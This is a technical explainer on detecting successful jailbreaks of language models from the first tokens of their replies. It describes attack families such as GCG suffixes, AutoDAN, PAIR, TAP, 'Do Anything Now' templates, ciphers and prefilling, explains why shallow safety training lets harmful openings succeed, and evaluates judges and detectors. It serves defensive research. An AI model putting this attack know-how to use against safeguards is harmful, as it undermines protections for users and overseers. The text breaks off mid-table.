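# Detecting Successful Jailbreaks from a Language Model's First Output Tokens, and Testing Detectors on Unseen Attack Families

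## Jailbreaks, attack families and the first tokens of a reply

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Developers train the models they release to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions on breaking into a house. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model comply with such a request anyway. The base request is the harmful request before an attacker rewrites it or surrounds it with other text. Attackers have many procedures for turning a base request into a jailbreak, and jailbreaks produced by the same kind of procedure form an attack family.

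A jailbreak attempt succeeds only if a judge (a person, a rule or another model) rates the full reply as harmful compliance. Attempts often fail, and the attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that succeed. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a separate safety classifier may flag harmful text only after it has reached the user. Early detection instead uses the prefix, which is the first n tokens of the reply (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A detector can use the words of the prefix or the probabilities behind them, usually for only the m most likely candidates at each position. For example, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use n = 5 positions and m = 50 candidates at each in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*. Whether this little information can be enough depends on how a model produces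 a reply and where in the reply its refusals appear.

### From logits to a reply

At each position the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\ell_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{\ell_i/T}}$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the logit of token j, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. At T = 1, a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. The software running the model then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. It adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities,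 each of which depends on the prompt and every earlier token.

Two detectors that read the same logits at different temperatures can rank the same pair of prompts in opposite orders. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of three tokens. One prompt produces the logits 10, 9 and 1, and another produces 10, 8 and 8. At T = 1, the top token has a probability of 0.73 on the first prompt and 0.79 on the second, so the model looks more confident about the second. At T = 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, so the order is reversed. This happens because the higher temperature shrinks the gaps between tokens, and the second prompt has two moderately likely alternatives that both gain probability.

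Since the model conditions every token on its own earlier output, the first few tokens narrow what follows. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured this effect with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with one refusal and one harmful reply. They ran the pairs through the base models of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have no safety training, and recorded the probability each model gave to the actual next token. For both refusals and harmful replies, this probability rose sharply after the opening positions and then levelled off. A reply tends to continue as it began, whether by refusing or by answering, but this is not guaranteed. Lyu and colleagues' theory assumes that next-token probabilities approach 1, while they treat measured values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do.

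### Why refusals show in the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (June 2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply. Their paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, is the best-known account of where safety training acts. Their first piece of evidence is that refusals nearly always began with the same few words. On the 330 harmful instructions of the HEx-PHI benchmark, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

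These stock phrases have a large effect on the text after them. Qi and colleagues forced base models to start their replies with a refusal phrase. Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions with no forced opening, 16.4% when the reply began with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". The longer phrase cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had evidently taught both models how to continue a refusal, so safety training had little to add beyond the first words.

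Qi and colleagues then compared safety-trained models with their base versions token by token on a set of harmful replies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The gap was large at the first few positions and much smaller later. This implies that the protection should fail once a reply gets past its opening, and the conference version of the paper (Qi et al., 2025) reports that it did. The test used prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful one. Prefilling five tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat produced an attack success rate of 42.1%, and forty produced 57.0%. Random sampling can have the same effect by chance. Repeated sampling under varied decoding settings, with no change to the request, succeeded on 54.9% of the HEx-PHI instructions.

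Safety training changes little beyond the opening of a reply, partly because of the examples it uses. People who write refusals for training data do not write replies that start to help with a burglary and then stop. Reinforcement learning does not fill this gap, because it scores replies that the model itself produces, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalized. Qi and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that gives the first harmful token a probability of zero. The whole harmful reply then also has probability zero, even if the model would be certain to complete it once that token was in place.

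Lyu and colleagues give another reason. In standard training on example replies, the size of the correction to a token's logit is one minus the probability the model already gives that token. For example, if the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.1, its correction is 0.9, but if the twentieth word has a probability of 0.99 because the first nineteen make it nearly certain, its correction is only 0.01. The researchers prove a general form of this for two common training methods. Their proof relies on the near-certainty assumption, which real text meets only loosely, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

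If a model chooses between refusing and answering in its first few tokens, those are the right tokens for a detector to read.

### What has changed since 2024

The 2024 experiments used small chat models, but shallow refusal has turned up in newer models too. Zhang and colleagues found that a harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusal rates on the AdvBench benchmark from nearly 100% to below 10%, including for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. These drops are very large, even allowing for the fact that the test looked for refusal keywords only in the next 50 tokens and so would miss a model that refused later or in unusual words.

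Training can extend a model's protection beyond the first tokens of a reply. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, and the success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar shift with staged safety training, which lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe reply by an average of 9.0 over positions 20 to 100, against 3.3 for the baseline. But when Zhang and colleagues used 500-token prefills to test models with this kind of deeper training, only about 40% of replies turned into refusals.

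A model that can recover late in its reply poses a new problem for early detection, because a reply that opens badly may still end safely. Training can also change the opening words themselves. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, so an unsafe reply earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little. In one of the paper's examples, about igniting fireworks from a distance, GPT-5 opens with "Sorry", withholds the technical figures, and then gives general safety guidance. A detector that looks for apologies would classify this reply as a refusal. It could also misclassify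 a permissible high-level answer as a successful jailbreak, since such an answer may begin without an apology.

Reasoning models add a difficulty because they write out their thinking before the answer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from two small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that the vast majority began with words like "Okay" or "Alright", including many that ended in refusal. The first word therefore no longer indicated whether the model would refuse, but changing it still had a large effect. Forcing the reply to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut the attack success rate on the StrongReject benchmark from 37.4% to 4.5% on the 8B model and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the 7B model.

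Some evidence suggests that the outcome can still be predicted early in such models, from their internal state. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first thinking token, whether its final answer would be a refusal. Across four open reasoning models, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the text of that token did little better than chance. They also cut the thinking short at various points and sampled several answers from each cut. After the first 20% of the thinking, answers from the same cut rarely disagreed.

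Ri and colleagues' result may not carry over to jailbreak detectors, because their classifier predicts whether the model will refuse or comply, and compliance includes answers to harmless prompts. The classifier also needs the model's final hidden state, which outside users of a commercial model cannot get. But the model computes its next-token logits from that state, so the full set of probabilities may carry some of the signal that the sampled token lacks. Tests of a detector on a reasoning model also need to specify whether the n tokens start with the thinking or with the visible answer.

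Some recent designs place the decision to comply or refuse after the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes training in which the model first writes an assessment of the request and then a decision token. The difference between the trained and untrained versions spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, and overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. For such a model, the decision token is the useful one to examine, wherever it appears.

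Diffusion language models fill in positions over a series of refinement steps, so the first token in the text may not be the first one the model finalizes. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) tracked the first 16 positions in one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and found that refusal words appeared somewhere as the leading candidate in 98% of the runs that ended unsafely and in all of those that ended safely. The two groups differed in how long the refusal words lasted. Most methods in the rest of this subject assume a model that writes from left to right, so they may not work on diffusion models.

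### The attack families

Chen and colleagues use an established division of jailbreaks by why they work. Some use competing objectives, creating a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions and its safety training. Others exploit mismatched generalisation, which arises when a model learns many languages and formats in pretraining but its safety training covers only some of them. The families below differ in how the attacker obtains the prompt. This matters more for detection because it shapes the prompt and the opening of the reply.

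In a gradient-optimised suffix attack, the attacker leaves the base request intact and adds a string of tokens after it, chosen by numerical optimisation. The string usually looks like gibberish. The standard example is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from 2023.

AutoDAN uses genetic search to produce readable text that goes before the request. It keeps a population of candidate prompts, varies and recombines them, and favours those that score best.

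Some attacks use a second language model to write the prompt. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has this model rewrite the request repeatedly based on the target's replies. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) does much the same but follows several lines of rewriting at once. PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) has the model recast the request using persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority.

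*Trained prompt generators.* With AdvPrompter, the attacker trains a language model to write readable suffixes. Most of the computation goes into that training, and each new jailbreak afterwards takes little more than generating a line of text.

*Fixed templates* are ready-made texts into which an attacker pastes any base request. Some contain a role-play scenario (the "Do Anything Now" prompts are the most famous), some a ban on the usual refusal phrases, and some an instruction to begin the reply affirmatively.

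*Ciphers and translation.* The attacker encodes the request or translates it into a language with little training data. The model may reply in the same code or language, which leaves a detector trained only on English openings with little usable signal.

In *multi-turn conversations*, the attacker spreads the request over several messages, none of which has to look alarming on its own. By the time the harmful reply begins, the earlier messages have made it seem like a natural next step.

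The labels "optimisation-based" and "fluent" can each apply to attacks from different families. An optimisation-based attack searches for prompt text by minimising a numerical loss or maximising a score. A fluent attack uses a prompt that reads as ordinary language, however the attacker found it.

| Attack | Optimisation-based | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | No |
| AutoDAN | Yes | Yes |
| PAIR, TAP | Yes, with a judge's score as the guide | Yes |
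| PAP | No | Yes |
| AdvPrompter | Yes, during the generator's training | Yes |
| Fixed templates | No | Usually |
| Ciphers | No | No |
| Translation | No | Yes, in the other language |
| Multi-turn conversations | Only if a program searches for the messages | Usually |

Some readers will object to calling PAIR and TAP optimisation-based, as neither needs gradients. The search for a higher score is what counts here.

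Fluent attack prompts can evade the simplest defence, a filter on the prompt's perplexity (roughly, how improbable the text is to a language model). Candogan and colleagues note that GCG prompts have high perplexity, while AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP get around such filters. In Chen and colleagues' tests on six models, however, perplexity still partly separated AutoDAN prompts from benign ones, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.82. On handwritten prompts with competing objectives, it did no better than random guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.53. The surface text of such prompts offers almost no evidence of an attack, so a detector has to look for evidence in the reply.

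### The GCG objective

GCG has an unusually direct connection to the first tokens. The attacker fixes a target opening, typically an affirmative phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and looks for the suffix that makes this opening as probable as possible. Write x for the base request, s for the suffix, and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for the K tokens of the target opening. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss

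$$L(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p(y_i \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to one target token, given the earlier target tokens. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a small probability adds a lot.

For example, without a suffix, a model might give the first token of a three-token target a probability of 0.01, because it is about to refuse, and give the second and third 0.90 and 0.95, because they follow naturally from the first. The negative log probabilities are 4.61, 0.11 and 0.05, so the first token accounts for nearly all of the total loss of 4.76. A suffix that raises the first token's probability to 0.60 and leaves the other two unchanged reduces the loss to 0.67. The loss is therefore easiest to reduce at the first token, where a safety-trained model would normally begin its refusal.

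The formula covers only the target opening, not the text after it. The attacker relies on the model to continue from that opening, so Qi and colleagues call the objective a surrogate and see it as a direct use of shallow safety training. Their retraining experiment partly supports this view. Teaching the model to recover from harmful openings cut GCG's success rate on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. Because the attack optimizes for the opening, its effect tends to appear within the first n tokens. This holds only when the target is an affirmative opening, and attackers can choose other targets. A low loss also doesn't prove that the full reply is harmful, so detecting an attack and predicting its success are separate tasks.

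### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

A detector gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Its detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of positive cases it flags. Its false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of negative cases it flags. Suppose two detectors, A and B, each score the same 100 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts as high, middle or low, with attacks as the positive cases:

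| Score | A: attacks | A: benign | B: attacks | B: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Middle | 6 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Low | 4 | 900 | 0 | 880 |

If detector A raises an alarm only for high scores, it flags 90 attacks and 20 benign prompts, which gives a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold to include middle scores raises the detection rate to 96% and the false-alarm rate to 10%. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

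AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. There are 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs here. For detector A, the attack scores higher in 93,600 of them and ties in 5,880, which gives (93,600 + 2,940) / 100,000, or about 0.965. A score unrelated to whether a case is positive would give 0.5, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negative cases above positive ones.

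Detector B has an AUROC of 0.966, almost the same as detector A's, but at a false-alarm rate of 2% it catches 60 of the 100 attacks, while A catches 90. B's AUROC is still this high because B catches every attack at the lower threshold, where it also flags 12% of benign prompts, far more than most services could tolerate. AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, so although it is a reasonable way to compare how well two scores rank cases, it is a poor guide to how many attacks a deployed detector will stop.

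## Choosing what to predict and labelling the examples

Suppose a user pastes a request for burglary instructions into a role-play template, and the model replies "Sure, here is the scene" and tells a story with no usable instructions in it. The base request is harmful and the prompt is a jailbreak, but a strict judge would mark the jailbreak as failed. If the tokens after "Sure" had been sampled differently, the reply might have contained usable instructions. Anyone building a detector has to choose which of these facts it should predict. Papers often merge them, although each needs different training data.

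| Target | What carries the label | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request harm | The base request | Harmful requests, both plain and inside attacks | Harmless requests, including alarming-sounding ones and ones inside attack templates |
| Attack presence | The prompt | Jailbreaks, whether or not they work | Ordinary prompts, plain harmful requests, and harmless prompts in unusual formats |
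| Attack success | The prompt and a model's full reply | Jailbreaks whose replies the judge rates as harmful compliance | Failed jailbreaks from the same families, plus ordinary prompts |
| Continuation risk | The prompt and a prefix | Continuations that end in harm | Continuations of the same or similar prefixes that end safely |

Negative examples should be chosen to keep a classifier from learning a shortcut. A classifier for request harm needs harmless requests inside jailbreak templates as negatives, or it can learn to recognise the template instead. A classifier for attack presence needs plain harmful requests, or it can learn to recognise harmful topics. A success classifier needs failed attacks, or it can learn to recognise attacks in general. Ideally, the failed attacks use the same base requests as the successful ones, so that little differs between the two groups except the outcome.

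A dataset's builders know whether a request is harmful and whether it contains an attack before any model replies. Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the model, its decoding settings and the judge, so a label made with one model may be wrong for another. A label based on a single sampled reply is also noisy, because a prompt that succeeds in 30% of samples will usually be recorded as a failure. Models sometimes answer harmful requests that contain no attack. These replies are not jailbreaks, but a service would still want to stop them, so a dataset of attack success should state how it treats them.

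Failed attacks are easy to collect. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) ran nine fixed attacks on Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, using 100 harmful requests. They estimated that five of the attacks produced harmful replies less than 10% of the time. A role-play template (1.9%) and a JSON-formatting attack (3.0%) produced them less often than making the requests without an attack (3.5%).

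### A detector that looks perfect without failed attacks

A detector could use a single rule and raise an alarm if a refusal word appears among the m most likely first tokens. Some invented counts show what can go wrong.

| Group | Prompts | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 100 | 98 |
| Failed attacks | 100 | 98 |
| Ordinary questions | 100 | 2 |

In this example, the model gives refusal words some probability on nearly every harmful request, including those it goes on to answer. If the dataset contains only successful attacks and ordinary questions, the rule has a detection rate of 98%, a false-alarm rate of 2% and an AUROC of 0.98. If failed attacks replace the ordinary questions, both rates are 98% and the AUROC is 0.5, so an alarm does not indicate whether the attack worked.

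Adding a few failed attacks to a large pool of ordinary questions does not reveal whether a detector can tell successful attacks from failed ones. The same detector has an AUROC of 0.74 when the negatives are 100 failed attacks and 100 ordinary questions, but 0.93 when they are 100 failed attacks and 900 ordinary questions. A separate AUROC for successful against failed attacks avoids this problem, and it is the number to look for in any paper that claims to predict success. The prompts used as negatives in training are also worth checking.

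A detector of attack presence may be enough for some operators, since the user loses little if an alarm cuts off a reply that would have been a refusal anyway. But such a detector can't show which attacks succeeded, so it is of little use for measuring attack success or deciding which incidents to investigate. The rule in this example would also flag harmless questions on sensitive subjects whenever the model gives a refusal some probability.

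### What judges count as success

Early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. These labels are circular for a detector that reads the start of the reply, because they are determined by the same tokens. Labels from toxicity or moderation classifiers can be wrong because, as Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, and a harmful answer can use neutral language.

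Recent studies mostly use language models as judges. Mu compares six that recur in the literature, and they define success differently.

| Judge | Method | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | A classifier fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B | The reply is an instance of the harmful behaviour described |
| JailbreakBench | A single verdict from a prompted model | The reply meets a fixed rubric |
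| JailbreakRadar | Three criteria in a prompt | The reply adds content beyond the prompt, gives some requested information or shows willingness, and stays relevant |
| StrongREJECT | A refusal check, then ratings | The reply is not a refusal and is convincing and specific enough |
| JADES | Weighted sub-questions, each with its own score | The weighted score reaches 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| JailMeter | Extraction of relevant passages, then a verdict on them | The reply reflects the harmful intent and answers completely |

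If a reply agrees to help and then gives one vague, incorrect step, JailbreakRadar's criteria would count it as a success, but JailMeter's would not. Zhou and Wang use an even looser standard, which counts any attempt to comply, however vague or wrong. These standards define a jailbreak differently, so more careful judging would not remove the disagreement.

The choice of standard also affects how well any early detector can do. The first tokens may show whether the model has begun to comply, but whether it finishes with a complete and correct answer depends on its knowledge and on hundreds of later tokens. Success is therefore harder to predict early under a complete-answer standard than under an attempted-compliance standard, though the latter counts some useless replies as harmful.

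### Six judges on the same replies

Mu ran the six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. JailbreakQR has 400 replies from four models under five attacks. Three annotators labelled each reply as failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. JailMeter-Eva has 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, under eight attacks, and 73 of them are successes. It leaves out refusals, which makes it harder to judge.

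HarmBench has its own classifier. The other five judges need a general-purpose model to follow their instructions, and Mu used the same one for all five, an uncensored version of Qwen3.8-27B, partly so that it would not refuse to process harmful text. The main measures were accuracy (the share of replies on which the judge and humans agree), precision (the share of replies the judge labels successes that humans also label successes) and recall (the share of human-labelled successes that the judge also labels successes). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

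JADES scored best on every measure on both sets. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of JailbreakQR and 95.2% of JailMeter-Eva, and it mislabelled 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successful. StrongREJECT came second, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench came third, with an accuracy of 88.3% on JailbreakQR. JailbreakBench had the lowest F1 on JailbreakQR, at 81.2%. Its accuracy on JailMeter-Eva was 85.5%, but more than a third of the attacks it labelled successful there had failed according to the annotators (a precision of 64.7%).

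JailbreakQR's human annotators did not always agree. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so some of the remaining gap between JADES and the annotators may be noise in the labels. Both datasets are in English only.

Mu set out to check whether the judges behave consistently across attack families but gives no results by family. The judges ranked in broadly the same order on both datasets, which share only one attack (PAIR). This is mildly reassuring, but a judge could still be too lenient on one family and too strict on another, since such errors can cancel out in an average.

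There is reason to expect such differences. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some attacks had much lower success rates under its judge than in the original papers. These attacks typically restate the request, split it up or rewrite it repeatedly, and the result can drift from what the attacker first wanted. The model then answers a different question, and a lenient judge counts the answer as a success. A GCG suffix leaves the base request intact, so this error should be rarer with GCG.

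### JailMeter's results

JailMeter tries to remove the text that an attack adds to a reply, such as role-play dialogue or program code, before judging the rest. One component splits the reply into chunks, and another extracts the chunks relevant to the original question. Two others score the extract for relevance and conciseness and send feedback for another round of extraction. The loop stops when a combined score no longer improves or after a set number of rounds. A final component then judges whether the extract gives a complete answer.

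Huang and colleagues tested it on JailMeter-Eva, which they built from 60 harmful questions and 11 attack methods. Three annotators independently labelled a random sample of 100 replies and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86, another agreement measure with a maximum of 1. The results below use GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, except those for HarmBench and Llama Guard, which are themselves classifiers.

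| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.30% | 53.45% | 84.93% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% |
| Refusal keywords, then Llama Guard | 77.88% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy is misleading here. The judge that combines refusal keywords with Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) missed all 73 successes but still had an accuracy of 77.88%, because the other 257 replies were failures. JailbreakRadar labels too many replies as successful. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled 305 of the 330 replies this way, and the annotators agreed on 72 of them.

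Repeated extraction seems to help. Accuracy was 87.88% with only the last component, 90.91% with one round of extraction added, and 97.27% with the full loop. In a small timing test, the full loop took about ten model calls and 54 seconds per reply. Huang and colleagues also trained a single 7B model to imitate the whole process, and it reached 95.15% accuracy.

JailMeter's 97.27% accuracy is probably too optimistic for other settings. The annotators applied the same complete-answer standard that JailMeter uses, which gives it an advantage over judges with other definitions. The result also depends heavily on the underlying model: accuracy fell to 91.21% with GPT-4o and 92.00% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recall was only 6.85% with Qwen2.5-7B. Huang and colleagues recommend GPT-4o mini because it agreed best with the human labels, but these are the labels of the test set itself. In Mu's comparison,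 which used a different underlying model, JailMeter ranked below JADES on this dataset.

StrongREJECT varies even more, with an F1 on JailMeter-Eva of 37.5% in Huang and colleagues' test and 85.0% in Mu's. Huang and colleagues found that its precision and recall dropped to zero with GPT-5.1, and they suggest that stronger models apply its strict criteria too strictly. That explanation fits poorly with Mu's result, which came from a recent and capable model. The uncensored backbone may be part of the reason, though neither study tests this. A paper that reports using StrongREJECT without naming the underlying model omits a detail that can matter as much as the method.

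### How judge errors distort a detection rate

Judge errors carry over into every figure for a detector. Suppose a detector really flags 90% of successful attacks and 10% of failed ones, and its developer tests it on 330 replies, of which 73 are real successes. The developer labels them with a judge that has the HarmBench classifier's precision and recall from the table above. If the detector's alarms depend only on the true outcome, the expected counts are:

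| True outcome | Judge's label | Replies | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 62 | 55.8 |
| Failure | Success | 54 | 5.4 |
| Success | Failure | 11 | 9.9 |
| Failure | Failure | 203 | 20.3 |

The judge calls 116 replies successful, and the detector flags 61.2 of them, so the measured detection rate is 53% when the true rate is 90%. The measured false-alarm rate is 14%, against a true rate of 10%. In general,

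$$d_{\text{measured}} = P\,d + (1-P)\,f$$

where P is the judge's precision, d is the detector's alarm rate on the real successes the judge recognises, and f is its alarm rate on failures that the judge takes for successes. Even JailMeter's precision of 93.24% would lower the measured rate to about 85%.

The judge's errors can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the judge's 54 mistaken successes all open with "Sure" and the detector flags 90% of them too. The measured detection rate is then 90% and the measured false-alarm rate is still 14%, but the detector now flags 68.9 of the 257 real failures, so its actual false-alarm rate is 27%. The test doesn't reveal this because the judge and the detector make the same mistake, which is quite likely when the judge is lenient and the detector reads opening words.

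The judge's precision also depends on how often attacks succeed. If half the replies in the example were real successes, the same judge would have a precision of about 80%, and the measured detection rate would be 74% instead of 53%. A detector could therefore appear to do worse on a new family only because fewer attacks in that family work. Human labels for a random sample from each family would show how much of a gap comes from the judge.

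### Severity ratings

A yes-or-no label gives a vague paragraph about lock-picking the same weight as working malware. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a framework that grades jailbreaks by severity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework covers only cyberattacks and scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four factors: how much capability it adds, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Kumari's *Explained* lists the same factors and notes that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the draft before then. Anthropic had already published an early draft of its own severity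 framework.

These ratings cannot replace a judge's labels, because each rating applies to a whole jailbreak technique and a detector needs a label for each reply. A technique scores zero for added capability if it offers an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, even if individual replies clearly comply with harmful requests. The ratings are more useful for deciding which missed attacks would do the most damage.

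### Branch risk and the label for a prefix

A finished reply has one outcome, but a prefix can lead to many different replies. Its continuation risk is the probability that a reply continued from it ends up harmful. Zhou and Wang estimate this for prefixes of a single token (n = 1) and call it branch risk. They force the model to begin with a particular token, let it write the rest in the usual way, and repeat this many times, with a judge rating every reply. In symbols,

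$$h_x(v) = \Pr\big(J(Y)=1 \mid x,\; Y_1=v\big), \qquad \hat h_x(v) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R} J\big(Y^{(j)}\big)$$

Here x is the whole prompt, including any attack text, v is the forced first token and Y is the reply. J(Y) is 1 if the judge rates the reply as harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate on the right is the share of R sampled replies that the judge rates as harmful. It holds for one model, one judge and one set of decoding settings.

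Averaging the branch risks, each weighted by the probability of its first token, gives the prompt's overall chance of success. For example, suppose a reply can begin in only three ways:

| First token | Probability | Branch risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| "Sure" | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.054 |
| "Here" | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.028 |

The attack has a 9.1% chance of success before the model writes anything. The chance rises to 90% after "Sure" and falls to 1% after "I". A detector of attack success and a detector of continuation risk should therefore give different scores, and both scores can be correct.

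For each prompt, Zhou and Wang took the m = 100 most likely first tokens and sampled 100 continuations of each, giving up to 10,000 replies. The prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both plain and under nine attacks. They were run on Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, for a total of up to 30 million replies. Averaged over the nine attacks, the chance of a harmful reply was 46.8% on Gemma 3, 23.4% on Gemma 4 and 7.9% on Qwen3.8.

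They selected the plain requests for which the most likely first token led to no harmful reply in its sampled continuations, then searched the top 100 branches for one with a risk of at least 0.5. They found one for 53.1% of these requests on Gemma 3, 68.1% on Gemma 4 and 34.5% on Qwen3.8.

The models may still have been unlikely to take those branches. On Gemma 4, the average chance of a harmful reply to a plain request was only 3.5%, so the risky openings must have been improbable. They matter more when an attacker can force an opening by prefilling or make one more likely with a prompt. The percentages may also be somewhat high, because each one depends on the riskiest of 100 noisy estimates. An estimate near 0.5 from 100 samples has a standard error of 0.05.

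Each label must apply to a prompt and prefix together, because the same first token can carry different risks after different prompts. Zhou and Wang took the attacked prompts whose most likely first token had a risk of at least 0.5 and looked up the same token for the plain version of each request. On Qwen3.8, 56.7% of these tokens were among the plain request's top 100 but had a risk below 0.5 there. On Gemma 4, 75.6% were not in the plain request's top 100. A fixed list of dangerous opening words would therefore miss many cases or flag harmless ones.

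The judge also limits these results. It counts any attempt to comply, so a standard that required a complete answer would probably give lower branch risks. That standard would be hard to apply here because the replies stopped after 384 new tokens. The judge was also a version of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the three models under test, so its verdicts on that model's replies are not fully independent.

Zhou and Wang present the method as a measurement protocol, and it takes too much computation to label large training sets. Longer prefixes make exhaustive sampling impossible, because 100 candidates at each of five positions give ten billion combinations. A practical alternative is to take prefixes that the model produces and sample a few continuations from each. The streaming monitor ProbGuard is trained on similar sampled labels. With ten continuations per prefix, the standard error is about 0.16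 when the risk is near 0.5. Individual labels are therefore too rough to trust, but a classifier can still learn from many of them if the errors are random.

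## Tracking the balance between refusal and compliance

At every step of a reply, a model gives a score, or logit, to both "Sure" and "Sorry", whichever token it then writes. Comparing these scores roughly indicates where the reply is heading, without sampling any continuations. Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), published in May 2026, averages the logits of a list of compliance words, subtracts the average for a list of refusal words, and tracks the difference as the reply grows. It needs no training. Its developers also tested whether it can tell successful attacks from failed ones, which few early detectors have been tested on.

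### The margin and its summaries

TLO's compliance list has 21 entries, including "Sure", "Here's", "Step 1" and "Tutorial". Its refusal list has 26, including "I can't", "Sorry", "guidelines" and "illegal". Each entry is split into the model's own tokens, which gives 36 to 52 tokens per list, depending on the model. At each step, only the ten highest-scoring tokens from each list count. The margin at step t is

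$$S_t = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \in C_t} \ell_t(v) \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{v \in R_t} \ell_t(v)$$

Here $\ell_t(v)$ is the logit of token v, and $C_t$ and $R_t$ are the ten top-scoring compliance and refusal tokens. At T = 1, a margin of +1.5 means that the geometric mean probability of the compliance tokens is about 4.5 times that of the refusal tokens.

The pre-generation margin, $S_0$, is computed from the logits at the end of the prompt. The five-token mean is the average of $S_1$ to $S_5$. The crossing time, $t_{cross}$, is the first step from step 1 onwards at which the margin is negative. The TLO paper describes this as refusal becoming dominant.

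Two invented replies show how these work:

| Step | A: compliance | A: refusal | A: margin | B: compliance | B: refusal | B: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | +2.0 | 14.0 | 13.0 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 15.0 | 12.5 | +2.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 | +0.5 |
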